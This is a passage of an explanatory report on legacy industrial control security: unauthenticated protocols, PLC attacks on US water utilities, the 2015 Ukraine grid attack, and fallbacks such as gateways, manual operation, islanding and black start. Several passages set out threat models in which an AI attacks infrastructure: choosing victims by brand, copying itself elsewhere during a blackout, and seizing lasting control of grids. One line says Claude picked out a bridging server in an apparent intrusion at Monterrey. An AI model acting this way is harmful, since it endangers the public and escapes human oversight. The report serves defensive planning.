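Suppose a town wants to replace the programmable logic controller that runs the filters at its water treatment plant with a newer model that will do the same job. The device may cost a few thousand dollars, but the old control program often won't run on it, so an engineer has to translate the program, perhaps without notes from whoever wrote it in 2004. She then connects the sensors, tests every pump and alarm, and switches controllers while the plant is stopped or running by hand. If the controller performs a safety function, as many do in chemical works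 and nuclear plants, an assessor may have to approve the new system first.

Operators therefore wait until something breaks. NIST's guide to OT security gives the usual life of OT components as 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office computers, and some equipment lasts much longer. Thapa and colleagues list operators' constraints, including continuous operation, old equipment and limited windows for testing.

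Manufacturers often stop supporting a product long before its owners stop using it. Once a device reaches "end of life", its maker no longer sells it or releases security patches for it. Attackers routinely target such devices for that reason, according to *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a joint warning from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency. The agencies advise owners to replace or isolate the equipment and set a firm date for retiring it. If the maker has gone out of business, the source code may be lost, and then nobody can translate it into Rust.

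### Commands without a sender

Some equipment is insecure by design, meaning that it obeys any command it receives without checking who sent it. Modbus, a protocol published by the controller maker Modicon in 1979 and still used in plants all over the world, works this way. A Modbus command consists essentially of the number of the device it is for, a code for the operation and the value to read or change. On the original serial cables it also carries a checksum for detecting transmission errors, but nothing in it identifies the sender. That was reasonable when the cable ran between two cabinets in the same building, because anyone who could send a command was already on the site.

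If a manufacturer rewrites the Modbus software of a pump controller in Rust, an attacker can no longer corrupt the controller's memory with an oversized message, but can still stop pump 2 by sending a correct command, because the software is designed to carry out such commands. A formal proof has the same limit. If the specification requires the controller to carry out every valid Modbus command, a proof that the software meets the specification covers an intruder's commands as well as the operator's.

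Fixing this means changing the protocol. In 2018 the Modbus Organization published a version that checks the sender's identity, but both ends of a connection have to support it, and the utility has to issue and manage the digital certificates.

The problem extends well beyond Modbus. In 2022 the security company Forescout published 56 flaws in products from ten OT manufacturers. Most of the flaws came from missing or weak checks in the design. About three quarters of the affected product families had some kind of security certificate, so buyers could not have avoided the problem by asking for one.

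Attackers can tamper with industrial equipment without exploiting a flaw in its code. In a 2026 campaign, hackers linked to Iran used rented servers and the manufacturers' own programming software to connect to badly configured PLCs, according to the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026). They copied the control programs, changed them and in some cases disabled the logic that shuts equipment down or raises an alarm. At one victim, the altered program still did its normal job but overrode the instructions that kept the process within safe limits. This is closer to lasting control than stopping a pump would be, because the plant still appears to work.

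The security company Tenable makes the same point about the attacks on Siemens controllers that the NSA described in August. Its *Frequently asked questions about the active threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* says there is "no single patch, because there is no single flaw".

### A flaw that no patch will fix

Sometimes a device does check the sender, but the check is flawed. Rockwell Automation's Logix controllers, a widely used American family, are supposed to verify what connects to them, but three groups of researchers independently found a way around the check. CISA's *Rockwell Automation Logix Controllers (Update A)* gives the flaw the maximum severity score, 10 out of 10, and reports Rockwell's finding that a patch can't fix it.

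Rockwell disclosed the controller flaw CVE-2021-22681 in February 2021. In March 2026 Rockwell and CISA confirmed that attackers had exploited it, and CISA gave federal agencies three weeks to deal with it, according to SecurityWeek's *Rockwell Vulnerability Allowing Remote ICS Hacking Exploited in Attacks*. Rockwell Automation's *CVE-2021-22681* (2021), last updated that month, still lists the flaw as uncorrected and offers only workarounds. A controller with such a flaw stays exposed until its owner replaces it with one that lacks the flaw, and until then the owner can only restrict who is able to reach it.

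### Aliquippa and Muleshoe

The takeover of the Aliquippa controller left staff running the station by hand. WaterISAC (2023), the water industry's centre for sharing security information, connected the attack to a wider campaign by hackers linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The FBI's *IRGC-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit PLCs in Multiple Sectors* (2023) describes the campaign. The hackers compromised at least 75 American controllers between November 2023 and January 2024. All were made by the Israeli company Unitronics and had either the factory password or no password.

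Besides putting a message on the screen, the hackers replaced the control program with an empty one, which stopped the controller from working, and changed settings to stop the owners from reconnecting remotely. They also wrote a version for each type of device, including older ones. CTIIC's *Recent Cyber Attacks on US Infrastructure Underscore Vulnerability of Critical US Systems* (2024), a summary from the US intelligence community's cyber threat centre, reports that a few of the water utilities briefly shut down and switched to manual operation.

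The message on the screens called all equipment "made in Israel" a legal target, so the hackers seem to have chosen their victims by brand. An AI that wanted many victims at once could do the same, since controllers of the same make share weaknesses.

On 18 January 2024 a pro-Russian group got into the control systems of two Texas water facilities and tampered with pumps and alarms, so that water ran past the shut-off level and overfilled storage tanks, according to CTIIC. One facility was in the town of Muleshoe. Hammer, citing the US Treasury, writes that the attackers guessed the password of a control screen run by a supplier. The tank overflowed for 30 to 45 minutes before operators switched it to manual, the city manager told CNN (Newser's *In Texas, an Overflowing Water Tower Points to Russia*). A letter from Rep. Fallon's office mentions tens of thousands of gallons within two hours,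 which may be counted from the start of the intrusion. Drinking water was not affected, and the city replaced the hacked software, according to Government Technology (2024).

In nearby Hale Center, a town of about 2,000 people, the city manager counted 37,000 login attempts on the firewall in four days. Staff unplugged the system and ran it by hand, and the attack failed (Underground Infrastructure's *January 2024 water utility cyberattack in Texas linked to Russian hacktivist group*).

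Changing a password takes minutes, and American agencies have urged utilities to do it since CISA's *Exploitation of Unitronics PLCs used in Water and Wastewater Systems* (2023). Attackers still found many open controllers in July 2026. Many owners had apparently never switched on the devices' password protection, and the attackers used it to lock them out.

### How many devices are exposed

CISA counted more than 100 internet-exposed water systems that attackers targeted in July (Food Manufacturing, *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks*). Earlier reports had placed the attacks in 12 states (SC Media, *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA*). More than 30 of the systems were in Minnesota (Stengle and Tucker, 2026, *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant*). Some utilities lost pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes,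 and others had flooding.

OPB's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026) puts the number of American water and wastewater systems at more than 150,000, so the attackers hit fewer than one in a thousand. But they concentrated on two older controller models from one manufacturer, and more systems are surely exposed. In 2024 Censys, a company that scans the internet, found about 145,000 industrial control services reachable online worldwide, more than a third of them in the United States. A scan doesn't show whether a device runs a city's pumps or an office block's heating, so the Censys figure probably overstates the danger as much as the number of victims understates it.

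Hammer also cites an EPA finding from May 2024 that over 70 per cent of the water systems inspected since the previous September had broken basic federal security requirements. The violations included default passwords and logins that former employees could still use. The inspected systems may not be typical.

The evidence on power stations is thinner. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) cites a Telegraph report that Iranian-backed hackers caused a four-day shutdown at a British power plant in the summer of 2026. The shutdown did not affect the wider power supply, and nobody has said publicly which devices the hackers reached. Most of the documented victims are small water utilities. An attack on one of them affects a town, far fewer than the 100 million people in GovAI's scenario for the grid.

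### The replacement arithmetic

If equipment lasts L years and owners replace an equal share each year, the share still unhardened after t years is 1 − t/L, assuming every new unit is hardened. With a 20-year life, owners replace 5 per cent a year, so 75 per cent of the equipment is unhardened after five years and 50 per cent after ten. The table shows the results under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Unhardened after 5 years | Unhardened after 10 years |
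| --- | --- | --- |
| Equipment lasts 10 years | 50% | 0% |
| Equipment lasts 15 years | 67% | 33% |
| Equipment lasts 20 years | 75% | 50% |
| Equipment lasts 30 years | 83% | 67% |
| 20 years, but hardened models go on sale only after 3 years | 90% | 65% |
| 20 years, counting connections between two controllers | 94% | 75% |

The last row matters for protocols such as Modbus because two controllers can check each other's identity only if both are new. If owners replace controllers in random order, half of them are new after ten years, but both controllers are new in only a quarter of the pairs. In the meantime, engineers may leave the old protocol on in new controllers so that they can still communicate with older ones. The NSA advises owners to turn off protocols they don't need, such as Modbus, but a plant halfway through a changeover still needs them. A utility can shorten this period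 by replacing all the controllers at one site together.

Assuming that new units are hardened is also optimistic. In August 2026, attackers were targeting current models of Siemens controllers as well as old ones, often because owners had left the default settings in place.

Replacing 5 per cent of the equipment takes a year. On AISI's February 2026 estimate, the length of hacking task that AI systems can complete grows almost sixfold in that time. Even a faster replacement programme would not keep up. Renewing everything in five years would take four times the usual number of engineers and planned stoppages, and many new AI models would appear before it finished.

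Still, the comparison is a little misleading, because sending a command to a device that checks nothing takes very little skill, and attackers managed it in 2023 without any obvious need for AI. Obscurity protected much of this equipment. Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks told Sabin that attackers once had to obtain a device or study its manuals before they could target it. Some systems exist in perhaps a dozen places in the world, so learning about them wasn't worth the trouble.

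AI removes most of that cost. Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security puts it at "$3 and three minutes with an LLM" in Alspach (2026), *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*. His figure is a sales exaggeration, and the AI agents in PLCBench often failed to get any valid data from an unfamiliar controller. But the cost is clearly falling, which is bad news for a utility whose main defence was the obscurity of its equipment.

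### Disconnecting from the internet

Taking a controller off the public internet is the cheapest stopgap and would have stopped the attackers at Aliquippa. It is harder than it sounds because owners don't always know what is connected. CISA (2026) warns that operators, suppliers and contractors install undocumented cellular modems that routine scans miss, even at well-run utilities. The controllers in the July attacks were commonly wired directly to such a modem.

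Cellular modems let a small utility run remote sites without sending staff to each one. Officials in Plymouth, Minnesota, found compromised controllers at two water towers and 14 sewage lift stations, cut the controllers off from the cellular network and ran the sites manually, according to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*. A small utility can manage that for a few days, but doing it permanently would require enough staff to visit all 16 sites.

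Most utilities will therefore want a private connection. The FBI and EPA suggest several, including a private access point name (APN), which is a section of a mobile network closed to the public. But hackers got into the control network of the second Polish heat and power plant through a private APN. A private connection keeps out strangers who scan the internet, but does much less against an intruder who already has access to systems at the utility or its supplier.

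The agencies also noticed that contractors had set up several victims' networks in similar ways, which let attackers repeat a successful attack many times. A contractor who installed the same modem in forty towns could also fix all forty in one project, if someone requested and paid for the work.

### Dividing the network

Network segmentation means splitting a plant's network into zones, with firewalls that allow only certain traffic between them. If 40 controllers share one network, an intruder on any machine can send commands to all of them. Splitting that network into eight zones of five controllers would limit the intruder to five.

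The control server has to reach all 40, though, so an intruder who captures it gains as much as before. Segmentation also does nothing inside a zone, where the old controllers still accept commands from any machine. Every permitted connection is a possible route. In Monterrey, Claude picked out the server that linked the office network to the industrial one, the kind of machine that segmentation deliberately leaves exposed. Segmentation still helps against a very large attack, because each extra barrier slows the attacker and gives the defenders another chance to notice.

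### One-way gateways

A one-way gateway typically has a light source on the plant's side of a fibre and only a light sensor on the other, so no software mistake can let a command back through. The NSA suggests it for connections to the database that stores a plant's past readings. It gives the strongest guarantee of any stopgap, and that guarantee doesn't weaken as AI systems get better at finding flaws.

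Nobody can control a plant through a one-way gateway. That limit is acceptable for a power station with its own control room, but not for a water company that has to run dozens of unstaffed pumping stations remotely. Engineers also still have to bring in patches and new control programs, usually on a laptop or USB stick that may carry malicious software. If a utility leaves a supplier's modem running behind the gateway, attackers can use the modem to bypass it.

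### A filter in front of the old controller

Owners can also put a small computer directly in front of an old controller to make the checks that the controller doesn't. According to the FBI and its partners, a gateway can require a second proof of identity even if the PLC behind it has no such feature. Rockwell added a proxy device to its list of workarounds for the Logix flaw in 2021. The added computer could also filter commands, letting any computer read data but accepting changes only from one engineering workstation and only within a safe range.

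Gateways of this kind are among the components that ARIA wants verified, and they require far fewer installations than new controllers. A utility with 60 sites and ten controllers at each would take 20 years to replace all 600 controllers at 30 a year. With one gateway per site, a crew installing one a week would finish in 60 weeks.

AI may help defenders most with rare equipment. Security companies have had no reason to write a filter for a controller that exists in twelve places, and Wieczorek thinks AI agents now make such filters affordable. Somebody at the utility would still have to decide which commands to block, and a filter that blocked the wrong command in an emergency could do as much harm as an attacker.

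A filter fails if an intruder can get around it, for example through a second modem or a socket on the controller itself, or can take over an engineer's workstation. Many controllers have a physical key switch that, in the "run" position, stops such an intruder from reprogramming them, but it typically doesn't block ordinary commands to start or stop a pump. The FBI and EPA warn owners to check the program before they turn the switch to "run", because it will lock in whatever an attacker has already changed.

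The remaining protection for systems that hardening does not reach in time is equipment that no command can reach. CTIIC recommends safety systems that work independently of the control network. In a water tower, this could be a float switch wired directly to the pump's power supply that shuts off the pump when the tank is full. An intruder could still stop the pump and let the tower drain, but could not make it overflow.

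## Could grid islands and manual control keep services running after a breach?

A float switch in a water tower works because no command can reach it. Utilities can apply the same idea on a larger scale by having staff operate equipment by hand and by running part of a grid separately from a network that has failed. The best real-world test of manual control came in Ukraine in 2015, after hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers.

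### Ukraine, December 2015

The attackers first emailed office staff at Ukrainian power companies. Some employees opened the attached documents, which installed malware. The attackers then stole passwords and used them to log in remotely to the control networks, which did not require two-factor authentication. E-ISAC and SANS's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a joint study by the North American power industry's security centre and a training institute, estimates that the attackers had access for more than six months before the blackout.

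At about 3:30 pm on 23 December, the attackers struck three regional distribution companies within half an hour. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), operators at two of the companies saw their cursors move across the screen and open breakers. At the third, the attackers sent the commands from their own computer. *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) reports that they also changed passwords to stop the operators from logging back in. E-ISAC and SANS counted at least 27 disconnected substations, which must be too low because one company alone reported losing 30. Idaho National Laboratory puts the total at more than 50.

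The attackers then tried to slow the recovery. They ruined the small converters that carried commands from the control room to the substations, so the operators could not have closed the breakers remotely even with working screens. They wiped computers and scheduled backup power supplies to switch off, which left one control centre without electricity. They also flooded at least one company with thousands of phone calls, so customers could not get through.

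After the cyberattack on Ukraine's power grid, field staff could still drive to the substations. SANS's *Confirmation of a Coordinated Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* describes how they switched the equipment from automatic to manual and closed the breakers themselves. All customers had power again within three to six hours.

Manual recovery worked partly because a grid doesn't need constant input from its control system. A closed breaker stays closed until something opens it, and the SANS analyst had seen many utilities lose SCADA without any customer losing power. The attackers had also hit only local distribution. The national transmission grid was still supplying power to each substation, so closing a breaker was enough to reconnect customers.

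Restoring normal automation took far longer. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the companies still could not operate the substation breakers remotely more than two months later. Sobczak and Behr report that the worst-hit companies spent months in manual mode because they couldn't trust their networks.

The attackers may also have held back. Booz Allen Hamilton's *When the Lights Went Out* (2016) concludes that they probably wanted to send the Ukrainian government a message, not gain a lasting benefit. The attackers destroyed converters and hard drives but left the transformers alone. Crews can close a breaker in minutes, but they can't repair a burnt-out transformer on the spot. The weather was also unusually mild. Ukraine is therefore good evidence that manual control can undo a switching attack, but weak evidence about an attack intended to break heavy equipment.

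### Fewer crews and more automation

SANS warned that utilities which depend more on automation might not be able to restore large parts of their systems manually. For example, suppose 50 substations each need a visit that takes an hour, including the drive. Ten crews would finish in five hours, about as long as the recovery in Ukraine took. A utility that had cut its field staff to three crews would need 17 hours.

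Staying in manual mode takes many more people. A week has 168 hours and one person works about 35 of them, so keeping one person at a substation around the clock requires about five staff. Fifty substations would need roughly 240 people. Staffing all 55,000 American substations would take more than 260,000, about twice the number of power-line workers in the country. Utilities would have to staff only the most important sites and send roving crews to the rest.

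Staff also need to know how to operate the equipment by hand. Engineers who have always switched breakers from a screen may never have done it at the substation, and in some newer substations even the local control panel sends its commands through a computer network. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* advises companies to assume in their planning that a breached control system is actively working against safe operation. Crews would then have to rely on the meters on the equipment instead of the screens.

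FERC, the US energy regulator, and NERC studied a group of utilities and found that all of them could carry out their plans for restarting the grid without SCADA, though more slowly, especially in the later stages, which need the most coordination (FERC, 2017). The study assessed plans and general readiness but did not observe crews restarting the grid this way, and some of the utilities had never planned specifically for a restart without SCADA. The industry has also studied how to run the high-voltage grid after losing both the main and the backup control systems, which NATF's *Bulk Electric Systems Operations absent Energy Management System* (2017) compares to driving on a spare tyre.

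### Running part of a grid as an island

If attackers bring down the transmission grid, crews can't restore power by closing breakers, because the lines feeding them have no power. A town with its own power station may still be able to supply some of its electricity as an island, separate from the grid.

The island begins when a relay at the town's connection to the grid measures a voltage or frequency outside the normal range and opens the breaker there. A lost connection can be hard to detect, because the readings barely change if local generation happens to match local demand. An undetected island can endanger repair crews, who may assume that a disconnected line is dead. American standards therefore require rooftop solar systems to shut off within two seconds of losing the grid, unless they are designed to run as an island.

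The town then has very little time to match supply and demand on its own. Suppose it uses 40 megawatts, of which 25 come from a local gas plant and 15 from the grid. The plant's generators have a capacity of 30 megawatts, and their rotation stores enough energy to supply that output for three seconds. When the link breaks, the frequency starts to fall at (15/30) × 60 / (2 × 3), or 5 hertz per second. When a large grid loses 5 per cent of its supply, its frequency falls less than a tenth as fast. The town's frequency would drop from 60 to 58 hertz in 0.4 seconds, so relays have to disconnect customers automatically. If five lines carry 8 megawatts each, cutting off two leaves 24 megawatts of demand, which the plant can supply.

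After that, one generator usually sets the frequency and any others adjust their output to follow it. Losing the gas plant would black out the whole town, whereas a single power station supplies only a small part of a large grid's power. Operators have to rotate the power cuts among customers, since the island can't meet 16 megawatts of demand, and avoid reconnecting a factory whose motors would draw more than the plant has to spare.

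An island can keep a hospital, a water plant and some homes going, but usually not a whole town at its normal level. Engineers have to prepare it in advance by installing the relays, deciding which lines to cut first and making sure the local power plant can run without signals from outside. After the Ukrainian attack, E-ISAC and SANS recommended that utilities develop the ability to run their systems as islands while they replace equipment.

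### Restarting a dead grid

When no island survives, engineers have to perform a black start. A large coal or gas plant needs electricity for its pumps, fans and controls before it can generate any. If those take 6 per cent of its output, a 500-megawatt plant needs 30 megawatts to start, which a dead grid can't supply.

Engineers begin with a unit that needs no outside power to start, usually a hydroelectric plant or a gas turbine with its own diesel generator. FERC's definition of such units also includes plants that can stay running when they lose the grid. The engineers connect the unit to one line after another until they reach a larger plant and can start it. Along the way, they add customers in small blocks to keep the voltage and frequency steady. A common rule is to add no more than 5 per cent of running capacity at a time, so with 300 megawatts running, reconnecting a 200-megawatt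 city would take at least 14 steps. Each block may also draw far more power than it did before the blackout, because all its refrigerators and heaters start at once.

Finally, the engineers join the islands they have built. The current in each island alternates independently, so they must match the islands' voltage, frequency and timing before closing the breaker between them. Otherwise, the sudden force can damage generators.

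Only a few units can begin this process. A FERC and NERC study of nine American utilities found that most had at least two black-start units for each island in their plans, while one had only a single unit per island (i360Gov's *FERC-NERC*). Some utilities had fewer black-start units than ten years earlier, but the regulators still judged the number sufficient (Daily Energy Insider's *Federal study finds grid operators have sufficient blackstart resources*).

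Two black-start units protect against ordinary breakdowns much better than one. If each starts nine times out of ten and failures are independent, at least one will start 99 per cent of the time. But an attacker who can disable both through the same control software removes the benefit of having two. Black-start units can also fail together without an attacker. After a storm blacked out South Australia in September 2016, both of the grid operator's contracted black-start services failed, and engineers restarted the grid through a line from neighbouring Victoria.

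### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

The Iberian blackout was the largest recent test of restarting a grid. The grid collapsed at 12:33 pm Spanish time on 28 April. Spain's operator was receiving power from France over one line within about 15 minutes and from Morocco within about half an hour. It used those connections and hydroelectric plants to build up several islands. Portugal connects to other countries only through Spain, which was also blacked out, so its operator relied at first on two black-start plants, one hydroelectric and one gas-fired.

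| Event | What crews started from | Time to restore |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ukraine, 2015 | Live transmission grid | 3 to 6 hours |
| South Australia, 2016 | Line from Victoria | About 8 hours for most of the demand they could reach |
| Portugal, 2025 | Two black-start plants, later Spain | About 12 hours for the transmission grid |
| Spain, 2025 | Lines from France and Morocco, hydroelectric plants | About 15 hours for the transmission grid |

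All four times are encouragingly far below the week that GovAI's catastrophic scenario requires. But in South Australia, Portugal and Spain, nobody was trying to stop the restart. The Spanish engineers could trust their screens, and France had power to spare. If an AI attacked many countries at once, neighbours might have no power to send, or might refuse to connect to a grid that could still contain an intruder. An attacker could also wait until engineers had rebuilt half the grid and then open a few breakers, which might force them to start again.

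### Practising under attack on Plum Island

DARPA's RADICS programme, which began in 2016, aimed to restore power within seven days of a cyberattack too severe for utilities to recover from by themselves. From 2018, DARPA ran exercises on government-owned Plum Island, off Long Island, New York, using a small grid with no connection to the public one.

In November 2018 utility engineers and security researchers spent a week there trying to restart the grid after a simulated long blackout. They had to bring power from a generator through a chain of substations to a building that stood in for a vital facility, and keep it supplied while a team of hackers attacked them. The researchers tested power-line sensors and emergency communications that worked without the utility's network, and tools to identify which substation devices the hackers had altered.

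Such tools could let engineers restart a real grid while an intruder is still in the old network, by giving them another way to monitor the lines and talk to one another. But the exercise grid was tiny, the participants knew an attack was coming, and the attackers were a human team rather than thousands of copies of an AI. Plum Island is therefore better evidence that the method can work than that a national grid would be running again in seven days.

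### Engineering out the worst damage

A restart is only possible if the generators and transformers still work. Idaho National Laboratory's cyber-informed engineering tries to protect them by designing systems so that a cyberattack cannot cause the worst failures. In the laboratory's four-step method, a utility first identifies the few outcomes it could not survive, then maps every system and supplier that could contribute to them. Its engineers then work out how an attacker could cause each outcome, and finally change the design so that the attack no longer causes it.

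In 2007, Idaho National Laboratory showed that badly timed breaker commands could wreck a diesel generator of about 2 megawatts by reconnecting it to the grid out of step. A utility can guard against this by wiring a simple relay into the breaker's closing circuit. The relay measures the electricity on both sides of the breaker and physically blocks it from closing until they match. If the relay has no network connection and no software, an AI that controls every computer in the plant still can't make the breaker close at the wrong moment.

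Steffenson argues that this is becoming better value, because the cost of defending networks keeps rising while a design change is paid for once. Under his proposal, engineers can keep the digital controls for everyday work and add the relay to limit what those controls can do, without disconnecting plants entirely.

Cyber-informed engineering can't prevent every bad outcome. Breakers must be able to open to protect equipment, so an intruder with valid commands can still cut power. Simple devices also wear out, and operators can't adjust them remotely when conditions change. The method therefore does little about the first hours of a blackout. It is much more useful against the long outage that would follow if attackers destroyed transformers and generators, which is one of GovAI's two routes to a catastrophe.

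Ukraine's experience also influenced American law. The senators behind the Securing Energy Infrastructure Act argued that older, manually operated equipment had limited the damage there. Congress passed the act in December 2019 as part of a defence bill. It set up a two-year pilot for national laboratories and volunteer companies to find weaknesses and test ways of isolating the most important systems, including analogue devices and manual controls. It also set up a working group to develop a national strategy for cyber-informed engineering, which the Department of Energy published in 2022. The act did not require any utility to install a backup, so the pilot's influence depends on companies choosing to copy it.

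### Three months without outside connections

In *CI Fortify* (2025), the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, asks operators to be able to isolate vital operational technology from the internet and all other networks for three months while still delivering critical services. It also asks them to be able to rebuild those systems completely from clean copies stored offline. The American version has a similar but less specific aim of "weeks or even months", according to Fixed Intel.

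Australian, American and other allied agencies published joint advice on isolation in July 2026, which CISA (2026) announced. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), the agencies write of an "extended period" and do not repeat the three months. They describe an imaginary power company that isolates itself in five stages:

1. It stops staff from logging in to OT from home.
2. It stops remote logins from its own offices.
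3. It cuts every link between OT and other systems.
4. It cuts its less important links to other companies' control systems.
5. It isolates its vital systems completely.

The company decides in advance what would trigger each stage, so managers don't have to argue about it during an attack. Working in stages also makes a false alarm cheaper, because the first two stages cost relatively little.

Several of the agencies' recommendations address what went wrong in Ukraine. They want backup power supplies that nobody can control from the office network and a copy of the isolation plan on paper, which malware can't wipe. They also recommend testing the isolation of all vital systems, because testing only one may not reveal a shared dependency. Operators might discover, for example, that a plant's controllers get the time from a clock on the internet or that their own logins depend on a server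 in head office.

Winebrenner, of the security vendor Elisity, says most operators can't list the outside companies they depend on (longform.social). A vendor has reason to exaggerate, but CISA's warning about undocumented modems at well-run utilities supports his claim.

An isolated plant also misses software updates, and its staff must handle manually the work that computers used to pass between departments. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners accept that companies with many scattered sites may be unable to isolate each one. They advise those companies to treat any phone company's line as hostile and to encrypt everything on it with a separate device. Encryption protects commands on their way to the site, but the link still fails if the phone company's network does.

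The months the Ukrainian companies spent in manual mode are the closest precedent for a three-month isolation, but those companies could still buy parts, fuel and phone service from an otherwise working economy.

### What would run out first

Communications would probably fail first. Crews working manually need to talk constantly, because operators in the control room can no longer see what each breaker is doing. Mobile phone masts typically have batteries for a few hours, and many in Spain and Portugal lost service during the afternoon of the April 2025 blackout. A utility with its own battery-powered radios avoids this problem, provided the radios don't depend on the network it has just disconnected.

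Fuel would be the next constraint. A 2-megawatt diesel generator burns about 500 litres an hour at full load, so a week takes 84,000 litres, or about three road tankers. One hospital can arrange that, but thousands of hospitals, water plants and data centres would all need fuel in the same week, from depots that need electricity to pump it. The Australian Signals Directorate expects operators to compete for fuel, chemicals, equipment makers and security specialists in a crisis. Gas power stations also depend on electricity for their fuel supply. When Texas utilities cut power to customers in 2021, they also cut off some of the equipment that supplied gas to power stations.

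Many power stations also need a steady supply of water. A 500-megawatt gas plant with cooling towers evaporates roughly 350 cubic metres an hour. Some plants use a town's water supply, and the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona uses treated sewage. An attack on a water utility could therefore stop a power station once its storage ponds ran low. The utility's pumps in turn need electricity, so a grid island has to include both the power station and the water utility.

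Solar panels and batteries are harder to run by hand than breakers, which usually have a button or lever. They rely on inverters, which turn direct current into alternating current by switching thousands of times a second under software control. Staff can disconnect an inverter from the internet and let it run on its stored settings, or turn it off. If an intruder has already changed its software, turning it off may be the only safe choice. Solar power was supplying more than half of Spain's electricity just before the 2025 blackout, and a grid that relies on solar this heavily could lose most of its supply at midday if it had to turn off its inverters.

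Inverters can also help restart a grid. In 2020 ScottishPower used a 69-megawatt wind farm, whose inverters could set the frequency themselves, to re-energise part of the local grid without outside power. Before relying on such equipment in a grid island, owners should check that it works with the manufacturer's remote connection unplugged.

### What fallbacks take away from an attacker

Manual control and islands don't prevent disruption. The attackers of Ukraine's grid still caused a blackout, though crews ended it within hours. A few hours of confusion might be enough for an AI to copy itself elsewhere.

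Fallbacks work better against coercion, because a threat to open breakers is much weaker once crews can close them and cut the remote link. More malicious emails reached Ukrainian energy companies in January 2016, but Sobczak and Behr know of no further physical disruption from that campaign. The companies were already alert by then, so manual operation may not be the reason. An attacker could still exploit the labour that isolation requires. If a credible rumour of an intrusion can send hundreds of staff into the field for a month, a few rumours a year could exhaust a utility without any attack on its equipment.

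A fallback protects against lasting control by an AI better than any of the software defences, because even an AI that is very good at finding flaws can't send commands through a control network that staff have unplugged.

But staff will only disconnect an intruder they suspect. Idaho National Laboratory identified 34 signs that Ukrainian staff had a good chance of noticing in the 575 days before the blackout, yet the attackers still succeeded. Disconnecting the network also doesn't remove code already in the controllers, which could run weeks later without further instructions. The Australian Signals Directorate therefore wants operators to be able to rebuild their systems as well as isolate them. A utility that made its backups after the intruder got in could reinstall the malicious code.

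The fallback also depends on keeping field crews who can do the work. They cost money every year, and a utility may need them for a cyberattack only once in several decades, if ever. An AI that runs the grid well in normal times would make them look even less necessary.

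## Why do utilities underinvest in security, and which rules could change that?

A utility pays for its field crews, new controllers, gateways and night-time monitoring, while most of the benefit goes to people who would otherwise lose power or water.

### A $2 million measure that doesn't pay

Suppose a $2 million measure would cut a utility's yearly risk of a serious attack from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. An attack would cost the utility $10 million in repairs and lost sales, and society as a whole $1 billion, mostly in closed businesses, spoiled goods and hospital emergencies. On average, the measure would therefore save the utility $0.1 million a year (1 per cent of $10 million) and society $10 million a year. At that rate, society would recover the $2 million in about ten weeks, but the utility would need twenty years.

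If the measure lasts ten years, the utility spends $2 million to save $1 million, so a manager who turns it down is acting in the company's financial interest. Economists call the other $990 million of damage an externality, a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision. The example doesn't depend much on the exact risk estimate, because society would still break even if the measure cut the yearly risk by only 0.02 percentage points, a fiftieth of the assumed amount.

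A water or power utility usually keeps its customers even when it lets them down, because nobody else owns the pipes or wires. Its terms of service also usually protect it from claims over outages unless it was grossly negligent. *Who Pays?*, Surnow's analysis for the think tank CSIS, reports that Colonial Pipeline paid hackers $4.4 million in 2021. The pipeline's shutdown also left filling stations across the south-eastern United States without petrol, and their customers bore the consequences.

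The gap is even wider for the kind of attack GovAI describes, which would need intrusions at dozens to hundreds of sites. A utility that spots an intruder can warn all the others, but nobody pays it to do so.

### Rate cases, town councils and clean years

Investor-owned companies supply most Americans with electricity, and state commissions set their prices. A company that wants customers to pay for better security has to ask its commission in a rate case, a formal hearing that often takes most of a year. Until the commission agrees, the extra spending comes out of profit. Under the usual formula, the company recovers what it spends on staff but earns a return only on what it invests in equipment, so it has a reason to prefer buying a firewall to hiring someone to monitor it.

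Commissions are also under pressure to keep bills down. The average American household paid $188 a month for electricity in the third quarter of 2026, up 5.6 per cent in a year, according to J.D. Power figures in T&D World's *DOE Launches $237M Grid SCALED Initiative to Boost Domestic Supply Chains* (2026).

Towns own most water systems and about 2,000 electric utilities. Most of those electric utilities serve 10,000 people or fewer. Town councils have to weigh buying a firewall against repairing a burst main. In 2021 the Water Sector Coordinating Council, an industry body, surveyed 606 American water and wastewater utilities. About 38 per cent spent less than 1 per cent of their budget on securing office IT, and about 45 per cent spent less than 1 per cent on securing operational technology (OT). Utilities that answer a security survey probably take security more seriously than those that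 ignore it, so the true shares may be higher.

Few of these utilities have anyone watching their networks at night, which takes about five full-time people. In Littleton, Massachusetts, Volt Typhoon stayed in the town's electricity and water utility network for more than 300 days, and the staff learned of it from the FBI. Surnow expects AI to widen the security gap between large and small organisations. AI companies have given early access to their best security models mainly to large firms, and small ones may lack the money and staff to use them even if they get access.

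People also can't see the benefit of a security measure that works. In the example, a utility has a 90 per cent chance of going ten years without an attack if it buys the measure and an 82 per cent chance if it doesn't. Most towns that spend nothing will therefore have a clean record, and voters and regulators can't easily tell whether that record comes from luck or good management.

### How hard would a rule have to push?

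In the example, the utility is $1 million short of buying the measure. The table shows what would make up the difference, ignoring interest.

| Lever | What would make the utility buy the measure |
| --- | --- |
| Grant | Half the price, or $1 million |
| Rate recovery | A regulator who lets it charge customers for half the price |
| Liability | Bearing $20 million of an attack's cost instead of $10 million |
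| Fine for going without | About $0.3 million per failed audit, with an audit every three years |
| Insurance | No discount would be enough, because a fair one is the same $0.1 million a year |

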